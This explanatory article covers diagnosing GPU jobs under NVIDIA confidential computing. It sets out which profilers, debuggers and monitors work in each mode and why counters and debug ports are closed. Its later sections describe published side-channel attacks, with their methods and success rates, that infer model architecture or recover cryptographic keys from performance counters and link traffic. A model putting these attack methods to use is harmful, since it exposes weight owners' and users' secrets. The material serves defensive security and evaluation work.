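# Profiling, debugging and logging in GPU confidential computing mode

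## What a confidential GPU protects, and from whom

Confidential computing (CC) means running code on hardware that keeps memory unreadable to the machine's operator and can prove its configuration to a remote party. The operator, usually a cloud company, runs the physical machine and its hypervisor, the software that divides one machine into several virtual ones. Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks, and CC extends that protection to data a processor is working on. NVIDIA brought CC to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models, with its Hopper generation in 2023. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support on the later Blackwell and Rubin generations too.

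One use of confidential GPUs is to run a closed model on someone else's hardware without handing over its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The same secrecy makes jobs harder to debug. When a program crashes, runs out of memory or slows down, engineers normally inspect the machine, but the GPU's production setting blocks many of the ways they would do this. Whether a workaround is safe depends on what the hardware hides and from whom.

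### How the CPU and GPU form one protected domain

On the CPU side, data is protected inside a confidential virtual machine (CVM), whose memory the host system and hypervisor cannot read. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP processor features provide this protection. A circuit in the memory controller encrypts whatever the CVM writes to its private memory, using a temporary key unique to that CVM. This circuit does not cover the GPU, which has its own memory and needs unencrypted weights and data to compute on. An operator can also tap the PCIe bus that links the GPU to the CPU. NVIDIA has published only outlines of how it extends this protection to the GPU. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) pieced together the details by instrumenting the open parts of the driver and checking what they saw against NVIDIA's patents.

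The first piece is a memory firewall. When the GPU starts in confidential mode, it marks off a protected region of its memory, and the firewall blocks the host from that region and from most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the register blocking on an H100, a Hopper GPU, by reading the whole 16 MB register window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. With the mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. Another 1,042 locations still returned a value. Their functions are not all public, and the researchers asked NVIDIA to explain them. The hardware also stops a compute engine that has accessed protected memory from accessing anything outside it, so a kernel (a function that runs on the GPU) cannot write the weights directly to a place where the host can read them. Copy engines can move data out of protected memory, but they encrypt it.

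During start-up, the NVIDIA driver in the CVM and the firmware on the GPU agree on a secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which keeps the secret hidden from anyone reading the traffic between them. From that secret they derive separate encryption keys for the GPU's different engines and, for the copy engines, for each direction of transfer. The cipher, AES-GCM, attaches a tag to each message so that the receiver can detect tampering. Both ends also count messages, so a recorded message fails the check if an attacker sends it again.

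The GPU still cannot read the CVM's private memory, so data passes through a bounce buffer in shared memory, which the host can also read. To load weights, software in the CVM encrypts a block and places the ciphertext in the buffer. An engine on the GPU fetches it, checks the authentication tag and decrypts the block into the protected region. Results return through the same process in reverse. Blackwell GPUs can skip the buffer and encrypt data on the PCIe link itself if the CPU, firmware and driver all support it.

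*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that any request or response entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted. In the driver versions that Gu and colleagues tested, however, the contents of driver commands were encrypted but most of the surrounding metadata was unencrypted in the shared buffer, so an operator could follow the status of driver calls. Large transfers on one path also took measurably longer than small ones, which reveals something about their size. These results suggest that an operator cannot read the contents but can still observe some of the activity. Gu and colleagues reported both findings to NVIDIA, and later drivers may behave differently.

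A weight owner can check that these protections are on through attestation, a signed hardware report of firmware and settings. Each GPU carries a private key from the factory, and a key that descends from it signs a report of 64 measurements. A verifier compares these with reference values NVIDIA publishes for each driver and firmware release, and the CPU supplies similar evidence about the CVM. The weights arrive on the machine encrypted, and a key-release service sends the decryption key into the CVM only if the evidence matches the weight owner's policy. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* states that any component that can access plaintext weights, prompts or intermediate tensors (the arrays of numbers a model computes on the way to its answer) must be inside the attested boundary. By that rule, a profiler or log collector that handles such data belongs inside too.

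*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that a CVM's attestation report does not identify who operates the machine, while CVMs do not defend against physical attacks. NVIDIA's design covers basic physical attacks, such as a probe on the PCIe bus, but excludes sophisticated ones. An owner of model weights therefore has to establish by means other than attestation who controls the building where the machine is housed.

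### The four settings

With CC off, the GPU is an ordinary device whose memory the host can read. CC-on, the production setting, activates all protections and disables the performance counters (hardware registers that count events such as memory reads or active cycles). Devtools mode keeps the encrypted data paths but re-enables the counters for developers, and attestation shows that the GPU is in this mode. Protected PCIe mode, which exists only on Hopper, assigns eight GPUs and the four switches between them to one CVM. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not traffic between GPUs.

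Blackwell does not need that last compromise. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes confidential computing across up to eight GPUs, with encryption on NVLink, the fast connection between them. If the setting does not match the owner's policy, attestation fails. NVIDIA (2025) warns in the release notes for its trusted computing software that a GPU started in devtools mode will fail attestation, so a job that depends on a production key may stop before its first kernel runs.

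### How engineers ordinarily diagnose a GPU job

On an unprotected machine, an engineer with a broken or slow job has a familiar set of tools. NVIDIA supplies a version of each.

| Kind of tool | NVIDIA's version | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline profiler | Nsight Systems | Where does the time go across the CPU, the GPU and the copies between them? |
| Kernel profiler | Nsight Compute | Why is this one kernel slow? |
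| Debugger | cuda-gdb | What values do the GPU's threads hold at this line of code? |
| Memory checker | Compute Sanitizer | Which access fell outside the memory the program had reserved? |
| Core dump | GPU core dump | What state was the GPU in when the kernel failed? |
| Driver log | Xid messages | What kind of error did the driver report, and when? |
| Fleet monitoring | DCGM (Data Center GPU Manager) | Which of many GPUs are idle, full, overheating or failing? |

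The tools collect very different data. A timeline profiler records when each kernel and each copy starts and ends. A kernel profiler reads the performance counters, often running the same kernel several times because the hardware can count only some events at once. Both use CUPTI, NVIDIA's programming interface for tracing and profiling, as do most other GPU profilers. A debugger reveals more because it displays the contents of memory while the program is paused, and a core dump can save those contents to a file. Fleet monitoring mostly collects coarse figures such as temperature, memory in use and the share of time the GPU was busy.

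Support desks often ask for driver logs first. Crusoe, a cloud provider, tells customers in its support page *How to Capture NVIDIA logs* to collect Xid messages, the numbered errors that the driver writes to the system log, after any GPU error. It also asks for the memory's error-correction status and a bug report that an NVIDIA script generates. According to Google Cloud's *Generate NVIDIA bug report for Blackwell GPUs*, the script alone omits low-level hardware data on that generation, such as internal register values and the physical state of the NVLink connections, that engineers need for certain link faults and slowdowns. Repairing a GPU job therefore routinely involves sending files off the machine to other people.

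### The operator, the weight owner and the visiting researcher

Outside research on a closed model involves three parties. The operator runs the machine. The weight owner holds the model and decides which configuration may decrypt it. The visiting researcher wants to run experiments on the model and may also have secrets, such as test questions that lose their value once the model's developer has seen them.

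Neither of two published schemes has a separate role for a researcher who may run code beside the weights but must not take them away. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) covers a model owner, a data owner who sends inputs and receives outputs, and a service provider. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists seven parties. The closest to a researcher are the end user and the application developer, and NVIDIA trusts neither with unencrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also note that the owner of a model with dangerous capabilities may wish to keep the weights out of its own direct reach, which would put its engineers in much the same position as the researcher.

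Under NVIDIA's model, no administrator of the host, storage or data centre should be able to see weights, keys or decrypted memory through normal control of the platform, although the operator can still switch the machine off, cut its network or decline to launch the CVM. The hardware does very little to protect against the researcher, because it isolates the CVM from what is outside and the researcher's code runs inside. Gu and colleagues stress that the CVM holds all the sensitive code and data before they go to the GPU and has full privileges to configure the GPU, so a compromise of the CVM also undermines the GPU's protection. An administrator's account inside the CVM gives much the same access without a break-in.

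Keeping weights from a researcher therefore depends on software limits on what the researcher may run and what leaves the CVM, such as user permissions, blocked network routes and output filters, and on a person who reviews files. Attestation helps indirectly, because if those limits are part of the measured system image, the weight owner can confirm that they are in place before releasing the key. However, this makes the image slower to change. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* explains that when an emergency repair changes a measured component, production keys stay locked until someone has reviewed, approved and registered the new measurement. An engineer who adds a debugger to a measured image should expect the same delay.

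Whether a diagnostic file is dangerous depends on who receives it. If a GPU core dump containing a slice of the model's weights is saved to the CVM's encrypted disk, the operator cannot read it, but a researcher who is allowed to download files from that disk can obtain part of the model. A timeline trace contains no weights. It lists the kernels in the order they ran, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a model's architecture as essentially the order and layout of its mathematical operations. Sharing the trace with the researcher or the operator may therefore be a serious disclosure if the model's owner keeps the design secret, though it reveals little if the design is published. An error log that quotes the prompt on which the job failed does not expose the weights, but it can reveal the researcher's unreleased test question to the weight owner.

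In its guidance for operators, NVIDIA recommends "enough signal to debug availability, not enough to reconstruct confidential payloads". The host reports hardware health, GPU mode and network reachability, while the CVM reports throughput, latency, GPU utilisation and application errors without their contents. The model provider decides which events the workload emits, and the operator decides whether to collect them. This split is sensible for keeping a service running, but a researcher debugging a wrong tensor or an illegal memory access will usually need finer detail than it allows.

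### Two kinds of researcher access

Some researchers get a shell (a command line) inside the CVM. They can read logs as they appear, rerun a failing step with different settings and start any tool that the GPU's mode and their own permissions allow. This is the quickest way to find a fault, but it also makes the weight owner most dependent on the software limits. A researcher with administrator rights can read the weights directly, so only the controls on outgoing data prevent the researcher from sending them outside the CVM.

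Other researchers never enter the CVM. They submit code for the parties to approve and receive filtered output. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot of this arrangement by the non-profit OpenMined with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. It ran on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud, using the small public model GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's tests. The researcher first wrote the evaluation against mock assets, which were fabricated but had the same interfaces as the real ones, and submitted it with policies on inputs, outputs and running conditions. The real assets moved into the protected machine only after both organisations had reviewed and signed the code, and only the authorised party received the results. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds,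 including 1 minute and 11 seconds for transfer, execution and delivery. The researcher could still see the model's full architecture, a gap the team left for later work.

Evaluators have since used the method on a commercial model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluation group AVERI and then Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside GPU enclaves, another name for such protected environments. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

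When researchers must submit code for approval, nobody can attach a debugger on impulse, and rerunning the job with one more line of logging may require another round of approval. Mock assets will expose a misspelt argument or a mismatched interface, but a small mock model may not reproduce an out-of-memory error or a slow kernel that depends on the real model's size. In the 2024 pilot, the protected machine shut down as soon as it had sent the results, and the procedure removed any remaining state. Under such rules, a core dump or trace outlives the job only if the approved code wrote it and the output policy allowed its release, so researchers have to choose their diagnostics before they know what will fail.

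## Which diagnostic tools work in which mode

NVIDIA describes which diagnostic tools work in each mode in release notes, manuals and a white paper published between 2023 and 2026, and some of these documents conflict. NVIDIA groups its drivers into numbered branches, such as R550 and R580, and support for a tool can change from one branch to the next.

On a single GPU in CC-on mode, Nsight Compute does not work, but GPU core dumps and basic status queries should. NVIDIA's documents conflict on timeline tracing, though the later ones rule it out. The table below shows whether each tool works in each mode, with the year of the supporting document, if any. "Unknown" marks combinations for which NVIDIA's CC guides and release notes give no clear answer. The last column covers the production setting in which one CVM has several Blackwell GPUs.

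Two rows, JTAG and the management controller, concern access from outside the CVM. JTAG is a hardware port that engineers use to test and debug chips. The management controller is a small separate computer on a server's motherboard that technicians use to administer the machine remotely.

| Tool | CC-on, one GPU | Devtools | Protected PCIe | Blackwell multi-GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nsight Compute | No (2025) | Documents conflict | No (2025) | No (2025) |
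| Nsight Systems | Probably not (2025), though listed as working in 2024 | Probably (2024) | No (2025) | Probably not (2025) |
| CUPTI | Probably not, though listed as working in 2024 | Probably (2024) | Probably not (2025) | Probably not |
| cuda-gdb | No (2024) | Yes from CUDA 12.2 (2023), but unstable from R580 | Unknown | Unstable at best |
| Compute Sanitizer | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
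| GPU core dumps | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Probably |
| nvidia-smi and its library, NVML | Yes, for status (2026) | Yes, for status (2026) | Yes, for status (2026) | Yes, for status (2026) |
| DCGM | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| JTAG | Disabled (2025) | Unknown | Unknown | Disabled (2025) |
| Management controller | Card health only (2025) | Unknown | Unknown | Card health only (2025) |

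### Nsight Compute and the performance counters

Nsight Compute reads the GPU's performance counters, which CC-on mode disables because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. Devtools mode re-enables them, and Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it as the mode for developers who need to profile an application. Nsight Compute should therefore probably work in that mode.

However, NVIDIA's *Known Issues* page for Nsight Compute rules out profiling on a GPU in "any Confidential Computing mode". The page has no date, but it mentions the 580 driver, so it is probably no older than the white paper's August 2025 edition. Read literally, the exclusion includes devtools mode, because devtools is one of the three values of the CC setting (on, off and devtools). Devtools mode may have other gaps too. In *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* (Nertney, 2023), NVIDIA's administration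 script prints the warning "some functionality may not work" for a GPU in devtools mode, but does not list the functions affected.

Both documents could be right if the hardware allows access to the counters in devtools mode but NVIDIA does not support Nsight Compute in that mode. Or the exclusion may have been meant only for the production modes. A researcher should not plan an investigation that depends on Nsight Compute in devtools mode until someone has tried it on the same GPU and driver.

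NVIDIA's R580 release notes, from August 2025, list Nsight profiling as unsupported in Protected PCIe mode. Administrators can't combine Protected PCIe with devtools mode either. *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing* (Nertney, 2026) gives Protected PCIe a separate switch, describes the modes as mutually exclusive on each GPU, and tells administrators to turn CC mode off before selecting it. If a slowdown appears only when a model runs across eight Hopper GPUs, a researcher therefore has to reproduce it with protection off, or find a smaller version of the problem that fits on one GPU in devtools mode.

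### Nsight Systems and CUPTI

Nsight Systems depends less on the counters, because its timelines consist mainly of start and end times. NVIDIA formally released CC on the H100 with the R550 driver. In the February 2024 release notes for that driver, NVIDIA (2024) described its developer tools as supporting "profiling only". It listed CUDA tracing in Nsight Systems, the CUPTI interfaces and GPU crash dumps as working, and excluded debuggers such as cuda-gdb.

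The position looked different in late 2025. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) states that firewalls block developer tools such as Nsight Systems in CC mode. These are presumably the GPU's hardware firewalls, since the guide gives the blocking as an example of a basic incompatibility with CC. NVIDIA's *CUPTI Result Codes* also lists a dedicated error code, `CUPTI_ERROR_CONFIDENTIAL_COMPUTING_NOT_SUPPORTED`, and explains that CC mode allows neither profiling nor tracing. The page describes interfaces that NVIDIA removed in CUDA 13.0, the toolkit released with R580, so it is current to at least August 2025.

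The notes do not specify a mode, so the R550 list may describe devtools mode. That would resolve the conflict over tracing but create one over debugging. According to NVIDIA's *CUDA-GDB* manual, CUDA 12.2 added support for debugging in devtools mode, and R550 came with the later CUDA 12.4. If the R550 list describes CC-on mode instead, the two documents are consistent about the debugger, but NVIDIA must later have removed tracing or stopped supporting it.

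The later documents deserve more weight for R580 or newer, so CC-on mode probably blocks Nsight Systems and any other CUPTI-based profiler on those drivers. A short test is still worthwhile, because it takes a few minutes and a working timeline would save a lot of guesswork. Tracing probably works in devtools mode, based on the R550 list and the white paper, although the description of the CUPTI error makes no exception for that mode.

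### Debuggers, memory checkers and core dumps

The reliability of cuda-gdb depends on the driver version as well as the mode. The manual for CUDA 13.3 lists unstable debugging as a known issue when CC is enabled on driver 580 or later. NVIDIA does not describe the symptoms or distinguish CC-on from devtools mode. A program that hangs under the debugger on this setup may have no bug, so the engineer should run it again without the debugger before looking for a deadlock.

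On Hopper, an engineer could try a driver older than R580 in devtools mode, where the warning does not apply. This option is not available on eight-GPU Blackwell machines, because the R580 notes still listed a limit of one GPU per CVM for Blackwell.

According to the same warning, core dumps should still work. NVIDIA had already listed GPU crash dumps as supported in 2024, so this is the only detailed diagnostic on which the two documents agree. An engineer can get a core dump without attaching a debugger to the running job and open it later in cuda-gdb. However, neither document mentions Protected PCIe, and the driver reports CC as off in that mode, so a researcher should test core dumps there before relying on them.

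Compute Sanitizer, the memory checker, does not appear in the R550 notes, the R580 notes or the *Secure AI Operations Guide*. It may run in CC-on mode because it works mainly by adding checks to a program's GPU code, which does not require the performance counters. However, it also needs access to the running program through the driver, which CC could restrict. Running it on a tiny program with a deliberate out-of-bounds access would show whether it works on a particular machine.

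### Monitoring from inside and outside the CVM

`nvidia-smi`, NVIDIA's command-line status tool, runs inside the CVM. Nertney's 2026 guide uses it to check the GPU's mode and, on multi-GPU machines, the state of the NVLink connections. The tool and NVML, the library beneath it, can therefore reach the GPU, though some readings may be missing. The command `nvidia-smi -q` prints everything the driver will report, so a researcher can run it once at the start and note which fields are blank or unavailable.

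The R550 and R580 notes do not mention DCGM, the fleet monitor. DCGM takes many of its coarse figures from NVML, and those should be available wherever `nvidia-smi` can read them. For finer measurements of how busy each part of the GPU is, it uses performance counters, which will probably fail in CC-on mode. A dashboard may therefore have some empty panels even when the GPU is working normally.

Outside the CVM, the operator can see much less than usual. On an ordinary server, a technician can use the management controller to update firmware and read a GPU's temperature and performance counters. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs block every management path that could reach a customer's data and limit the rest to anonymous information about the card's health. They also state that JTAG is disabled in confidential mode. Neither statement specifically covers devtools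 mode or Protected PCIe.

The operator can therefore tell a researcher that a card is overheating or faulty, but cannot determine from outside the GPU why a kernel crashed. Evidence about the job has to come from inside the CVM.

### Support on newer drivers

Many of the table's entries are older than the software on a current machine. In August 2025, NVIDIA allowed only one GPU per CVM outside Protected PCIe, a limit it described as temporary. The white paper from the same month already described Blackwell's multi-GPU mode. A user later confirmed in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that systems with eight B200 GPUs worked with full NVLink encryption on the 590 driver. By April 2026, Nertney listed multi-GPU B200 machines among the supported combinations.

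The entries for Blackwell multi-GPU are therefore based mostly on general statements about CC, several of which NVIDIA published before customers could use that configuration. The cuda-gdb warning does apply to this configuration, because it covers 580 and later.

Drivers have continued to change. NVIDIA's *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)* (2026) gives a release date of 3 August 2026, a year after the R580 notes for CC. For an engineer on R595, the table is a guide to what to test, particularly where it relies on the 2024 notes.

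### How a blocked tool shows itself

The clearest symptom is an explicit error. CUPTI has a separate error code for CC, but several other errors also stop a profiler and have different remedies. All names in this table begin with `CUPTI_ERROR_`.

| Error | Cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| `CONFIDENTIAL_COMPUTING_NOT_SUPPORTED` | The GPU's CC mode forbids profiling and tracing | Check the mode; more permissions will not help |
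| `INSUFFICIENT_PRIVILEGES` | The user lacks the rights to profile, possibly because the driver or an administrator has restricted the counters | Ask the CVM's administrator |
| `VIRTUALIZED_DEVICE_INSUFFICIENT_PRIVILEGES` | The hypervisor does not allow profiling of a virtualised GPU | Ask the operator |
| `MULTIPLE_SUBSCRIBERS_NOT_SUPPORTED` | Another tool is already connected to CUPTI | Close the other profiler or debugger |
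| `HARDWARE_BUSY` | Another program is using the performance-monitoring hardware | Stop that program and try again |

A profiler may report only an error number or a general failure message. A small test program can pass the number to `cuptiGetResultString`, a CUPTI function that returns the name of the error. Checking the name before asking for a change of mode can keep an engineer from mistaking a missing permission for a CC restriction and moving a job into devtools mode unnecessarily.

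An error can also come from the job itself. If the same error appears with no profiler attached, the profiler is not the cause. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, many CUDA functions return `CUDA_ERROR_NOT_SUPPORTED` under CC, including `cudaHostRegister`, which programs use to fix CPU memory in place for faster transfers. Direct memory access between GPUs fails in the single-GPU mode but works in Protected PCIe. CUDA's functions for sharing GPU memory between processes work in the single-GPU mode but fail in Protected PCIe.

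An empty or partial trace is easy to misread. Many machine-learning frameworks have their own profilers, which record CPU activity directly and use CUPTI to record GPU activity. If CUPTI returns an error, the framework can log a warning and carry on. The trace then opens normally and shows every CPU function call, but no GPU kernels or copies. Someone who missed the warning may conclude that the GPU was idle and look for a data-loading delay. To check that GPU activity is being recorded, an engineer can trace a program known to launch a kernel, such as a large matrix multiplication, and see whether the kernel appears.

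Some tools still run but give misleading results. The usual example is CUDA's event timer, which developers use to time GPU work. NVIDIA listed it as unsupported in the R580 notes and, a few months later, called it inaccurate in the operations guide. A script that uses this timer may therefore print a plausible but unreliable time.

An unset "ready" flag on the GPU can also look like a tool failure. In CC-on mode, the driver accepts no jobs until the attestation software or a user sets this flag. Devtools mode sets it automatically, so a profiling script developed in that mode can fail at its first GPU call in production, before the profiler has any effect.

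### Checking a particular machine

A researcher can find out which tools work in less than an hour, ideally before the model weights are on the machine. The order of the steps matters because each one rules out a cause that would make the next result ambiguous.

1. **Find the mode.** Run `nvidia-smi conf-compute -q` inside the CVM, then `nvidia-smi conf-compute -d` to check for devtools mode. Read all of the first command's output, because the CC state alone can mislead. In Nertney's example of a Protected PCIe machine, the CC state reads "OFF" and only the multi-GPU line reveals the protection. The setting survives reboots and power cycles, so a GPU that an earlier user left in devtools mode will still be in it. These commands are a convenience for the researcher, and the weight owner should continue to rely on attestation.

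2. **Record the versions.** Write down the GPU model, the driver, the CUDA toolkit and the version of each tool. The 580 driver is an important boundary for cuda-gdb. The versions also allow a colleague to judge whether a result from one machine applies to another.

3. **Run a small program with no tools attached.** Check first that the ready flag is set. A simple vector addition is a good choice of program. NVIDIA expects some of its own CUDA samples to fail under CC, including `simpleStream` and `simpleTexture`, and `p2pBandwidthLatencyTest` to fail in Protected PCIe mode, so those are poor tests of whether a machine works.

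4. **Check permissions.** The CVM's administrator may have restricted profiling, and a container can add restrictions of its own. For example, cuda-gdb needs a permission called `SYS_PTRACE` inside a Docker container. If a change requires reloading the driver, the administrator should plan for a GPU reset. As NVIDIA explains, unloading the driver in CC mode destroys the encryption keys it shares with the GPU, and the GPU will not agree on new ones until something resets it.

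5. **Try the tools one at a time.** Start with a timeline trace of the small program and look for its kernel. Then ask Nsight Compute for a single measurement. Keep the exact text of any error, and close each tool before starting the next so that they do not compete for CUPTI.

6. **Test a core dump.** Turn core dumps on, run a kernel that deliberately accesses an invalid address, and confirm that a file appears and that cuda-gdb can open it. With no weights or private prompts loaded, the file contains nothing sensitive.

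A researcher without a shell can put the same steps into a script and submit it for approval as the first job, with mock assets in place of the real model. The script should write a short report that lists each tool, its version and any error it returned. Reviewers can read the report line by line, which makes it much easier to release than a trace or a dump. The results hold only for that mode and those versions, so the script should run again after any change to the driver, the toolkit or the GPU's settings.

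## Why counters and debug ports are closed

A performance counter records how much work the hardware did, which often depends on things a program's owner wants to hide. Suppose a neighbouring program runs one layer of a neural network that has 1,000 inputs and stores each weight in two bytes. If the GPU reads 8 million bytes from memory while the layer runs, the layer has about 4 million weights and therefore about 4,000 neurons. Someone who saw only the count could work out the layer's width without seeing any weights. A count of active cycles shows how long the layer took, and a series of such counts can show how many layers the model has.

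Real counts are messier because they include inputs, results and whatever else the GPU reads at the time. To handle this, an attacker can record counts from known models and train a classifier to recognise the patterns.

Counts can also reveal secret values if a program does different work for different values. For example, if a login check compares a six-digit code one digit at a time and stops at the first wrong digit, the number of comparisons shows how many digits were right, so an attacker can guess each digit separately. An ordinary neural-network layer performs the same multiplications whatever its weights are, so its counts reveal the layer's size far more readily than its weights. The counts may also reveal something about the input, since a longer prompt takes more work.

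### NVIDIA's reasons

Nertney and Mandakolathur justify disabling the counters in one sentence, warning that the counters could reveal the GPU's behaviour and allow side-channel attacks. They do not say who would carry out such an attack.

The counters may be closed partly to keep the operator from reading them. On an ordinary server, a technician can log in to the management controller over its own network connection and read the GPU's performance counters, so an operator could follow a job without entering the CVM. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs prevent this by limiting the controller to data on the card's health.

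The JTAG debug port is a more direct threat than the counters because it can expose a chip's internal state to someone with physical access, and model weights are unencrypted inside the GPU. NVIDIA disables the port in confidential mode.

Closing these two routes does little harm to researchers, because the routes are used mostly by hardware engineers and the operator's technicians. But the main users of performance counters are developers working inside the CVM, so banning the counters restricts the people whose work CC is supposed to protect.

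### Spying on a program that shares the GPU

*Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known GPU attack, in which a spy program could derive the internal parameters of a neural network that another program was running. The attack applied a machine-learning classifier to counter traces and could recover details such as the number of neurons in a layer, according to UC Riverside (2018), where the researchers worked.

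The researchers proposed limiting how often a program could query the counters, or how precise the readings were. NVIDIA instead restricted which users could read them. Its *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, a help page named after the resulting error message, explains that drivers from version 418.43 on Linux and 419.17 on Windows can deny ordinary users access to the counters because of this attack. Administrators keep their access and can extend it to others.

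Since driver R610, an administrator can let a user or group profile either the whole device or only the activity within a program's own GPU context, and can grant hardware tracing separately. These permissions apply to every GPU the user can already access.

Under CC-on, NVIDIA assigns each whole GPU to a single CVM, so an outside tenant cannot get into the 2018 attacker's position. Two programs inside the same CVM can still share a GPU, for example the weight owner's model server and a visiting researcher's code. If the researcher has no administrator rights, the ordinary driver restriction would already prevent this attack, even with the counters switched on.

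### Spying across the links between GPUs

*NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez et al., 2025) showed that a program can use NVLink counters to spy on a program running on another GPU. Some of these counters add up the traffic of every program using a link, so the spy could see when the other program sent data and roughly how much. The study used two machines with eight GPUs each, a local server with P100s and a Google cloud machine with V100s. Both GPU generations are older than Hopper and have no confidential mode.

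The researchers recorded 50 traces of each of 18 applications, ten of them neural networks, and trained classifiers to tell them apart. They reported the results as F1 scores, which fall below 100% when identifications are missed or false. The spy also timed its own transfers, which slowed down when the victim was using the same link.

| Test | Timing alone | Timing and counters |
|---|---|---|
| 18 applications, two GPUs, Google | 96.77% | 97.78% |
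| 18 applications, eight GPUs, Google | 73.41% | 85.40% |
| 18 applications, eight GPUs, local server | 82.27% | 90.91% |
| 50 animated characters, two GPUs, Google | 86.86% | 91.56% |

In the last test, the spy worked out which of 50 characters the victim was drawing with the graphics program Blender. Adding the counters raised the score in all four of these tests, but most of the accuracy came from timing. In another test, with 18 applications on four of the Google machine's GPUs, the best score was slightly lower with the counters (88.60%) than without them (89.17%). When the counters were slowed to one reading per second, the F1 score on the characters was still above 40%, compared with about 2% for random guessing. When the researchers removed the counters and estimated their values from timing, the score was still above 83%. The spy used the CPU's clock for this, so restrictions on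 GPU timers would not have stopped it.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the character test between two virtual machines, which had two GPUs each and shared a link that neither was using. The spy identified the character with an F1 score of 88.57% by reading only the counters on its own GPU. An administrator-only rule would not stop this attack, because the spy administers its own virtual machine and can choose its driver. The researchers set up both virtual machines themselves on one rented server, whereas a real attacker would first have to get onto the same server as the victim.

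Most confidential configurations prevent this kind of spying. A CVM with one GPU cannot use direct memory access between GPUs, so its job should produce no NVLink traffic to watch. Protected PCIe mode gives all eight GPUs and their switches to one CVM, so no other VM shares the links.

It is less clear whether the leak exists on Blackwell, because a CVM can have up to eight GPUs and an operator might divide a server between customers. NVLink encryption would hide the contents of the traffic but not necessarily its volume. Zhang and colleagues did not test NVLink switches or any GPU newer than the V100. If the leak exists on Blackwell, disabling the counters on the victim's GPU would not be enough, because the spy in their experiment read the counters on its own GPU.

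### When the host reads the counters of a confidential CPU

The most damaging results come from CPUs. In *CounterSEVeillance*, Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues (2025) examined a CVM protected by AMD SEV-SNP from the position of a malicious operator. They ran a benchmark inside the CVM and found that the host could observe 228 of the 335 types of counter event they checked.

An operator also controls when a CVM runs. By interrupting it after almost every instruction and reading the counters each time, the researchers could tell which way the program went at each branch. They recovered all ten of the 4,096-bit RSA private keys they tested, each from a single signature and in under eight minutes. They needed 31.1 guesses on average to find a six-digit code in a login check like the one described earlier.

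AMD had treated counters as a way to identify which program was running, and did not consider that a security concern. Its response, *Performance Counter Side Channel* (2024), confirmed that SEV-SNP does not protect the counters and advised developers to avoid code whose execution path depends on a secret. It also announced a hardware feature, planned for Zen 5 and later processors, that protects a CVM's counters from this kind of monitoring. AMD's *SNPeek* (2026), a reply to researchers who had built a toolkit for measuring such leaks, describes the feature as introduced on Zen 5.

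Intel's TDX already switched the counters off whenever the processor entered a CVM. *Telescope* (Rauscher, Weissteiner and Gruss, 2026) found a gap in that protection. A processor core can run two threads at once, and eight counters on the tested Intel chip covered the whole core, so an attacker on one thread could use them to monitor a CVM on the other. The attack recovered a 2,048-bit RSA key with an average error of less than one bit and read protected memory at 52.6 bits per second. At that rate, reading a gigabyte of weights would take almost five years, but reading a 256-bit key whose location the attacker knew would take about five seconds.

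An attacker can hold this position under CC-on, because the operator still runs the host processor and the GPU's counter ban doesn't cover the CPU's counters. The threat matters for GPU jobs because the key that decrypts the weights arrives in the CVM's memory before the weights reach the GPU. A weight owner should therefore check the GPU's mode and also ask which processor generation the host uses and whether its counter protection is on.

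The operator can also use the CPU's controls for monitoring and dividing up cache and memory bandwidth. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* acknowledges attacks that use these controls. AMD considers such attacks outside what SEV-SNP promises to prevent.

### What the operator can still see of the GPU

The best evidence on the GPU side comes from Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University. They assigned one H100 to a CVM on an AMD server, tested drivers from the R550 and R570 branches, and recorded what passed through memory the host could read. They identified six paths between the CVM and the GPU.

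| Path | What the host could observe | What protection remained |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands | Queue positions, sequence numbers and element counts | Encrypted commands and replies |
| Driver memory transfers | Longer times for 4,096-byte transfers than for those of 8 to 256 bytes | Encrypted data |
| GPU memory faults | A pointer that moves each time the GPU logs a fault | Encrypted fault details |
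| Unified memory, which moves data between CPU and GPU automatically | Queue pointers and completion signals on the channel that sets it up | Signed set-up commands; encrypted working commands |
| Memory wiping | The wipe commands and their completion signals | Signed commands, so the GPU detects changes |
| CUDA programs | Unknown | Unknown |

An operator could learn a fair amount about a job's activity from these signals. The researchers concluded that the element count in each driver message's unencrypted header could identify some command types with high accuracy. The fault pointer would show that a program had made an illegal memory access, but not where or why. The wipe commands would show when the job released GPU memory.

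The timing result covers only 4,394 small transfers that the driver made over the life of one CVM, and sizes from 8 to 256 bytes were hard to tell apart. Model weights probably travel through the copy engines instead, so the result may not apply to them.

An attacker could also tamper with some of the exposed fields. They might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder driver commands by changing the queue positions, even if they could not read or forge a command. An operator might also falsify the signal that a memory wipe had finished. A strange driver failure on an untrusted host could therefore be deliberate in principle, although a bug is far more likely.

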